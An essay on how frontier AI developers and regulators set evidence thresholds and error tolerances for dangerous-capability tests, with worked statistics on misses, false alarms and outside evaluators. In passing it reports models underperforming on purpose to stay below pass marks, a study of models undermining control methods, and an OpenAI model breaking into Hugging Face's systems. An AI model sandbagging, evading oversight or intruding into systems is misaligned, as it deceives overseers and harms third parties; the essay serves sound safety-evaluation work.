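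OpenAI doesn't specify how often a model has to succeed before it "can" do these things, and the number of attempts a test needs depends on that rate. If one team takes "can" to mean succeeding once in ten attempts and another takes it to mean once in 1,000, the second team could need about 100 times as many attempts to have the same chance of missing the capability.

Terms such as "significantly help", "meaningful" assistance and "hardened" leave more room for interpretation. Different readings of "hardened" may partly explain why Irregular and OpenAI's experts got different results with Astra. A developer could make such terms more precise by naming reference systems, such as a particular browser with particular defenses switched on.

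OpenAI's two documents also define serious harm very differently. The newer one covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so its bar for deaths is at most a twentieth of the older one's. Yet its top two tiers for biology and cyber have nearly the same descriptions as the older document's High and Critical tiers. Helping someone kill 50 people presumably takes a less capable model than helping someone kill thousands, so one would expect a lower harm limit to come with lower capability thresholds. OpenAI evidently doesn't base its capability thresholds on its figures for harm.

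OpenAI and Anthropic both use numbers in their thresholds for AI research. One sign of Critical ability in OpenAI's framework is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

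Even with these numbers, it is hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again to say that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. It also wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's measure, which the company calls a lagging indicator, can confirm a speedup only after the model has been producing it for several months. OpenAI pairs it with an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but does not define that sign numerically.

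### Anthropic's move away from preset tests

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. Its rules included spending 1 percent of computing power on elicitation and keeping the sixfold buffer described earlier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

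Within a year, Anthropic found problems with its policy's specifications. The policy listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, with a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered a stronger test, then acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. It also concluded that the abilities it had chosen as a threshold for autonomy did not call for stronger safeguards at the levels it first considered. A model reaching those levels would now prompt further testing.

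In October 2024, Anthropic dropped preset tests and required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It argued that preset tests could overlook new risks or raise an alarm well before real danger, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It also replaced its 1 percent rule for elicitation with a requirement to match the effort that attackers would probably make. The new requirement is closer to what matters, but an outsider can check a percentage of computing power more easily than a comparison with hypothetical attackers.

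In March 2025, the company also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its stated reason was that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. It promised to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic goes further in its 2026 policy, writing that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers whose models cross one make a strong argument that the risk is contained. For the lower biological threshold, for example, the argument should show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

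This standard covers the risk that remains after safeguards, which is more relevant to a release than ability alone. But it doesn't define how strong the argument must be, and people with different loss ratios would disagree about how low a probability of danger it has to establish. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge which arguments are adequate. It also presents the standard as a recommendation to the industry that it can't promise to meet alone. It commits to requiring a strong argument in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

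The change also affected what Anthropic assumes by default. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, so inconclusive evidence would favor treating the model as dangerous. Under the current policy, the threshold for automated research is met if "we determine" that a model has the ability or that progress has sharply accelerated, so inconclusive evidence would favor treating the threshold as not yet met. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems leans toward caution, since it applies once it is "plausible" that widely used systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic therefore has no single rule for inconclusive evidence, and readers have to infer the default from the wording of each threshold.

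### How OpenAI gets from scores to a verdict

OpenAI uses automated tests to screen every model that its Preparedness Framework covers. The results go to an internal group of leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organizations. If the model scores below the marks set for the automated tests, the group may conclude, without investigating further, that the model lacks the capability.

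The error rates depend on which models get a deep dive. In an invented example, the automated tests flag 95 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, while a deep dive flags 90 percent and 10 percent. The example assumes that the errors of the two stages are independent.

| Models that get a deep dive | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
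| Only those the automated tests flagged | 14.5% | 2% |
| Only those the automated tests cleared | 0.5% | 28% |

If OpenAI uses deep dives mainly to check alarms, it will prevent many false alarms but overturn some correct ones. If it uses them mainly to check clean results, it will catch more dangerous models but also raise more false alarms. The framework permits both, and the group has discretion over when to investigate a model that may be near the Critical level. The framework therefore leaves open the choice between the second and third rows, which matters more here than a small change in any pass mark.

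A single number also could not specify the aim of "high precision and high recall". Recall depends on the test and on what counts as dangerous, but precision also depends on how common dangerous models are. In the infrastructure test with 100 attempts and a pass mark of five, recall is 97.6 percent. If half of the models tested are dangerous, 95 percent of the alarms will be true. That share falls to 50 percent if one in 20 is dangerous, and to 16 percent if one in 100 is. A developer that promised high precision would therefore have to state how likely it thought a model was to be dangerous before testing, or promise a low false alarm rate instead.

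OpenAI gives the same aim for both of its levels, although errors at the two levels have very different consequences. A false alarm at the High level means needless safeguards. At the Critical level, the 2025 framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm could be far more disruptive. A miss could also do far more harm, because the Critical threshold for biology is meant to prevent threats that could kill millions. Since both losses are larger at the Critical level, the loss ratio could be higher or lower than at the High level, and one pair of error rates may not suit both.

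If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to use elicitation that overcomes the problem or to rely on a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. It also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. Neither rule includes a figure for how much to add to the measured score.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities it can test in a way that closely tracks the potential harm, so some risks have no threshold. It moved nuclear weapons to a research category partly because people can't fully study their development outside classified settings. This avoids false precision, but the framework's error rates, even if OpenAI published them, would leave out any danger in the areas that are hardest to measure, because there is no test for models to fail there.

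In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. It gives this as an example of a safety margin but doesn't promise to do the same every time. It also acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has it. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment, which would give later reviewers specific claims to check.

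These rules may soon change. The 2025 framework noted that OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged that Astra was at that level. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a long-term goal. The company doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is moving toward using reasoned arguments for part of what test scores were supposed to establish.

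### Google DeepMind's earlier alarms

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an outside summary of the previous version, describes frequent early warning tests with "alert thresholds" set below the critical levels. Google DeepMind (2025) added that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and that it ends its full assessment by explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

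In version 3.1, the company introduced tracked capability levels for significant risks that can appear in less capable models. According to another outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one of these levels leads to assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

An alert threshold and a tracked level both give an earlier warning. An alert threshold is a lower pass mark for the same danger, while a tracked level is a separate capability threshold, and a test can also be wrong about whether a model has reached it. In the infrastructure example, suppose the critical level is a 10 percent success rate and the tracked level is 5 percent. The test with 100 attempts and a pass mark of five catches nearly all models at the critical level but only 56 percent of those at the tracked level. A developer that adds a tracked level without adjusting its tests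 may therefore miss nearly half the models at that level.

A company with several levels of response can act on weak evidence more easily, because adding safeguards can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger than holding a model back. It can tolerate many false alarms for the mildest response and demand stronger evidence for the most restrictive. To do this consistently, it would still need a rough estimate of how likely each verdict is to be correct.

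### What test reports disclose

Companies seldom publish enough detail about each test for readers to work out the error rates themselves, which makes the lack of numbers in a framework matter more. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials behind it. None of the nine disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

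A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of responses behind it. If a company reports that 1 percent of responses were harmful, it may have found one in 100, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 5.4 percent, or 100 in 10,000, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Only the second result would rule out a true rate of 2 percent. Even exact counts can mislead when it is unclear what was counted, as with Anthropic's figures for Claude 2.

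Nine documents are a small sample, and Kaur looked at harm rates, which usually measure whether a model produces harmful output when asked. Tests of dangerous capabilities sometimes come with more detail. For example, Anthropic published scores and margins of error for its biological uplift trial with Claude Opus 4, although it wasn't clear what the margins meant.

Kaur proposes a reporting form with 22 entries for each type of harm. Developers would report the number of independent trials, the number of harmful results, the correlation between trials and an upper confidence bound. They would also report their evidence threshold and the loss ratio and prior odds behind it. In one entry, they would have to state the strongest claim that the test supports. When a test compares a harm rate of 1 percent with one of 0.5 percent, 138 trials with no harmful results are enough to claim that the odds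 of danger have halved, and 458 are enough to claim that they have fallen by a factor of ten. For a rate of one in 10,000, 520 such trials support only an upper bound on the rate.

Kaur argues that companies already hold all the data the form requires. This seems right for the counts but too optimistic for the detection rates, which a company can measure only by running positive controls. Kaur also admits that it is even harder to estimate how often the procedure raises an alarm about an acceptable model. Companies could still fill in the counts, units and confidence bounds with almost no extra work, and leave the other entries visibly blank until they have run the controls.

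### Arguments over numerical pass marks

Anthropic's experience gives the best support for leaving pass marks out of a framework. Its first tests needed replacing within a year, and its early autonomy threshold turned out to be below the level of danger it was meant to mark. A company that kept outdated pass marks would have wasted effort on false alarms or relied on tests that no longer measured the right thing. Numbers can also look more meaningful than they are, as with Anthropic's fivefold mark for the Opus 4 uplift trial, which was impossible to reach.

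If the mark is public, companies may also aim to stay below it. Because scores depend heavily on elicitation, a company could do this by trying less hard to draw the ability out. It could also train a model to do badly on the test's tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Kaur would counter such training by having independent bodies maintain test sets that developers can't see. Countering weak elicitation requires rules about elicitation as well as scores. OpenAI already commits to using the best available tools, the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but an outsider can't tell how much effort it made within those rules.

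But a reader can't check a verdict without knowing the rule that produced it. Suppose a company privately sets a mark of three successes for the infrastructure test with 50 attempts. The model succeeds four times, and the company then decides that five would have been more sensible. If it would raise the mark to five whenever the model scored three or four, its chance of a miss is 43 percent rather than the 11 percent it planned for. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who hope to release a model find faults in a test more readily when the result is inconvenient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, complained that the framework had no details about the capability tests. Without those details, readers can't tell a planned judgment from one changed after the results came in.

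Holistic judgment is a reasonable response to this difficulty, within limits. Evaluators should be able to discard a test that proves faulty and consider expert findings that no score captures. But this flexibility can lower the standard as easily as raise it. A company could limit that risk by letting evaluators raise an alarm freely on late evidence, but requiring a published explanation whenever they use such evidence to override one. This rule would make false alarms more common, so it suits a developer that considers a miss much worse.

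Companies also find it hard to learn from their errors without figures. Monitoring was not running on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Constantin reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI had recorded a 2 percent chance that the model had such abilities, one surprise would be weak evidence of a bad estimate, since any forecaster is sometimes surprised. Several surprises in 20 such forecasts, however, would show that the company's estimates were too low. An unrecorded impression that a model is probably safe can't be scored this way.

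The arguments against numbers are mostly arguments against fixing a pass mark for years, and they apply much less to an error tolerance. Suppose a framework limited the chance of clearing a model at the 10 percent threshold to 5 percent. Evaluators would need a pass mark of one success in a test with 29 attempts, two in a test with 50 and five in a test with 100. They could replace the test every month and recalculate the mark, while the tolerance stayed the same until the company changed its view of the harms. Better measurement wouldn't make the tolerance obsolete, because it reflects how much risk the company accepts.

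Such a tolerance would need a warning that it covers only misses due to chance, and that the total miss rate could be several times higher. A company could state one limit for misses due to chance and give a separate estimate for all other misses, acknowledging that the estimate is uncertain. Critics would object to the estimate, but they could then say which part they thought was too low.

A developer could keep its pass marks secret until the test is over. Before each test, it would give an outside evaluator the tasks, the grading rule, the elicitation plan and the pass mark, then publish the mark with the result. The developer could still improve its tests between models and keep confidential any tasks that might help someone build a weapon. Anthropic did something close to this when it preregistered its pass marks for the Opus 4.5 virus trial, which let readers see how near the model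 came to one of them.

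## Who sets the tolerance for error

A company that clears a model accepts some chance that its tests missed a dangerous capability, whether or not its framework puts a number on that chance. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the main say in that decision.

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterward. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

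At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test scores and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. The chief executive can also act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Directors who review such a decision have little to compare it with. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. Anthropic's reports must explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, so directors can examine the argument but have no set limit to check the executives' decision against.

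### Values built into the tests

Executives also inherit choices that other people made. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) considers people who form beliefs without weighing the consequences of error. A student may apply the 5 percent significance level only because a teacher said to. A hospital technician may prepare blood test results correctly without knowing how the equipment trades misses against false alarms. Both rely on a trade-off that doesn't reflect their own values. It may reflect the values of an institution or of experts who set the convention long ago, or nobody's values if an engineer rushed a product out to meet a deadline.

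Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for past values that persist in a practice. This can easily happen in capability testing. Suppose an evaluator sets a pass mark for a weak model that only staff can use, and colleagues reuse the mark two years later for a public release. Missing a dangerous capability now matters far more, but nobody has decided to accept a greater expected loss.

Magnus argues that institutions need the means to revisit a practice when values or circumstances change. For a developer, a new kind of user or a much more capable model would be an obvious occasion to do so. Magnus doesn't conclude that everyone should reconsider the consequences of error at every step. That would lead to a regress, since judging those consequences means forming more beliefs that could be wrong, and an institution that kept reopening all its practices could not function.

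### Who pays for each error

Because most victims of a miss would be outsiders, a company that counts only its own losses can reach a very different decision from one that counts everyone's. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, of which the company bears 5, and a false alarm does 1 unit, of which the company bears 0.8. The loss ratio is 100 if everyone's losses count but 6.25 if the company counts only its own. The company would then release a model that was up to 13.8 percent likely to be dangerous, while someone counting all the losses would stop at 1 percent. The 520 clean trials in the earlier example left a 6.8 percent chance of danger, so the company would release that model and someone counting all the losses would not.

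The conflict also affects whether a company is willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version discouraged such declarations, which could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Companies have reasons to be careful. An attack traced to a model could ruin its developer, and executives may care about the victims. OpenAI accepted delay and expense over Astra when it could have called the evidence inconclusive. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so beyond a certain size a disaster gets worse for the public without getting worse for the company. Outsiders also can't tell from a company's good intentions which losses it counted.

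### When competitors are less careful

Both companies let competitors' behavior affect how much risk they accept, on the reasoning that a release adds less harm if attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. Suppose the loss ratio is 100 and a rival's unprotected model would enable 90 percent of the same harm anyway. A miss then adds only a tenth as much harm, and if the loss from a false alarm stays the same, the loss ratio falls to 10. The highest acceptable probability of danger rises from 1 percent to 9.1 percent, although the company has learned nothing new about its own model.

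OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition stops OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. If the other developer weakened its protections again, OpenAI could lower its own further and still be more protective.

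Anthropic's clauses have changed more. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started from strict requirements and permitted exceptions, while the current policy starts from a lower level of protection and adds requirements in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained the risk, it will match their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it does.

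Anthropic might also make errors in applying these clauses, by judging a careful competitor careless or a careless one careful. It requires "strong evidence" that competitors are careful before the stricter rule applies, which makes the first error more likely than the second. It also expects to often lack the information to tell whether a competitor is careful.

The argument about added harm is sound for a single release but can mislead when every company uses it. Each company can correctly say that stopping alone would change little, yet together they create a risk that none would have accepted on its own. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. GovAI agrees that the problem is real but replies that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation.

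### What the law requires

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have based laws on the companies' voluntary frameworks, as GovAI notes. These laws mostly require companies to state and follow their own standards.

The European Union comes closest to regulating the tolerance for error. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign it must define and justify measurable risk levels or other criteria for deciding what is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements in a model's abilities. If a company finds a risk unacceptable by its criteria, it may not go ahead. The code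 sets no maximum probability of harm or miss rate, but officials can question whether a company's criteria and margin are adequate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess dangerous capabilities, and then to follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act defines catastrophic risk using much the same figures for deaths and damage as OpenAI's newer framework. It covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but doesn't specify how probable a harm must be before a company has to act.

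New York's legislature originally went further, passing a RAISE Act in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, so the state would have had its own tolerance, though a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

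Laws that punish a company for breaking its own safety framework can discourage it from making precise commitments. If a developer promises to keep the chance of missing a dangerous capability below 5 percent, a regulator may be able to prove that it failed, but a breach is much harder to prove if the developer promises only "appropriate" margins. A legislature that wants companies to publish a numerical tolerance would probably have to require it.

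### What outside assessors may judge

In the autumn of 2026, both companies gave outsiders a closer view of their work after signing a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices and uses its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

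Anthropic wants these evaluators to publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about risk. Its policy on formal external reviews lets reviewers disagree with any key claim in a risk report and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The policy doesn't restrict what they publish, apart from confidential information. A reviewer could therefore write that Anthropic had accepted too high a chance of catastrophe, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still make the decision. The policy requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or when the trust asks for one.

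Outside reviewers can still put pressure on a company by judging its evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It kept the original available and listed the differences, so readers can see how its opinion developed.

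A later dispute over whether Anthropic had reached the doubling in its threshold for automated research shows how closely evidence and tolerance for error can be connected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

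Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so in its view the chance that the factor exceeded two was probably below half. That chance could still have been well above 9 percent, which is enough for someone with a loss ratio of 10 to act as if the threshold had been crossed. METR could correct the description without deciding what probability is enough to treat the threshold as crossed. If Anthropic had published the probability that the factor exceeded two, readers could have applied their own tolerance for error.

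OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Both projects could show that OpenAI's procedures miss more than the company believes, but neither includes deciding how many misses are acceptable. Both also concern how models behave rather than whether they can help someone build a weapon.

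OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also says the agreements fall short of the promise. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such disclosure helps readers interpret a report that finds no problems, since that result means little if the assessors could not examine the most worrying material.

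### Officials decide on the evaluators' figures

One proposal applies Jeffrey's division of labor, in which scientists report probabilities and others act on them. Evaluators would estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, and public officials would decide whether that probability was low enough. Drug regulators already do something similar when they judge a company's trials. Anthropic favors having outside bodies judge safety arguments, and says countries should harmonize their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

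Having a government agency set the tolerance for error would take the decision away from the party that profits most directly. Some conflict of interest could remain, because a government may want its own country's companies to stay ahead and may argue that caution would help less careful rivals. Officials would also have to work quickly. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first public doubt about Astra to a firm verdict, and an agency without its own experts would depend on the company's account for most of that time.

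A single probability also gives officials too little information, since it depends partly on the evaluators' prior odds. A more useful report would list, for each of several prior odds, the loss ratio at which the decision changes, such as 13.7 for the 520 clean trials at even odds. Officials could then choose their own loss ratio openly. They would still rely on the evaluators' choice of tasks and on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities, so they would also need outside assessors.

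### Fixed public standards

A regulator could instead set one tolerance for everyone, such as a 5 percent limit on the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Companies would then know in advance what to expect. The main weakness, as Magnus's account suggests, is that a standard can outlast the circumstances that justified it.

A fixed miss rate also gives less protection as models improve. Suppose that tests miss 5 percent of dangerous models and clear every harmless one. A cleared model has about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous if 10 percent of new models are dangerous, but nearly a 17 percent chance if 80 percent are, even though every company has met the standard. A limit on the probability that a cleared model is dangerous would avoid this problem, but companies would then have an incentive to argue that their models were unlikely to be dangerous before testing.

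The standard could depend on the harm at stake and on who will have access to the model, and it could expire after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it. The regulator would then have to reconsider the trade-off periodically, but not for every release. Fixed standards seem most useful as a minimum, which officials or companies could choose to make stricter.

### Asking the public

The people who would suffer from a miss have a claim to be heard, but researchers have found it hard to measure how much risk people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer it from behavior, and estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from imposed risks that bring similar benefits. Most potential victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk, so this pattern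 would favor a low tolerance for misses. But people may put up with a risk because they lack alternatives or information.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants generally thought current risks were too high, but would accept more risk from things with greater benefits. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the results can't supply a figure for AI, but they suggest that a question about acceptable risk makes little sense unless people also consider the benefits.

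A survey could ask how long a delay in useful medical research people would accept to lower the chance of a deadly attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. The answers would give a rough loss ratio, though they might change a good deal with the wording. Opinion polls on AI usually ask whether people are worried or want more regulation, and the answers can't be used to set a pass mark. Asking for an acceptable probability of catastrophe isn't much better, since many people would reasonably answer zero, which no test can guarantee.

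A panel of citizens could hear evidence from both sides before deciding how much error to tolerate. Magnus cites Douglas's discussion of such procedures, which combine expert analysis with public deliberation, and notes that they make inductive risk a political matter as well as an ethical one. These procedures can't settle who belongs on the panel. A model released in California could help someone attack people in Kenya or Brazil, who would have had no vote.

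### Limits on risk to society

In other dangerous industries, regulators start with a limit on harm and derive technical requirements from it. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death, or about one death per 2 million people a year. Aviation regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these to failures of aircraft systems. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

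Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss a similar approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold would state directly how much harm, at what probability, is too much. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In their view, regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

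The UK Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Suppose a government applied that limit to the combined risk of AI-assisted attacks from all advanced models, and ten were in use. Divided equally, the limit would allow each model a risk of one in 50,000 per year. The highest acceptable probability that a model is dangerous then depends on how likely a dangerous model is to enable such an attack. The table assumes that 10 percent of models are dangerous before testing and that harmless ones always pass.

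| Yearly chance that a dangerous model enables an attack | Highest acceptable chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Highest acceptable total miss rate | Detections in a row needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.02% | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 165 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 15 |

The last column lists how many positive control runs the procedure would have to complete without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit. Many automated tests can be run 15 times, but running a full procedure with human experts 1,663 times is not feasible. Nobody knows which row is right, and the attack probabilities in the first column could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

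Engineers have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and aircraft parts fail, and these failures don't involve an adversary who looks for the weakest point. Even so, the calculation would help a regulator see which assumption matters most. In this case, better evidence about how often dangerous models lead to attacks would help more than a few hundred extra test questions.

Someone must also choose the societal limit and decide how to divide it among companies, and no estimate can settle either choice. A newcomer might reasonably object if established developers had already used up the total. A limit on harm alone also does not account for what people gain from a model. The UK regulator partly addresses these problems by treating its limit as a ceiling and requiring companies to reduce risks below it until the burden of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.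 Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to keep improving its tests and safeguards even after a model had met the limit.
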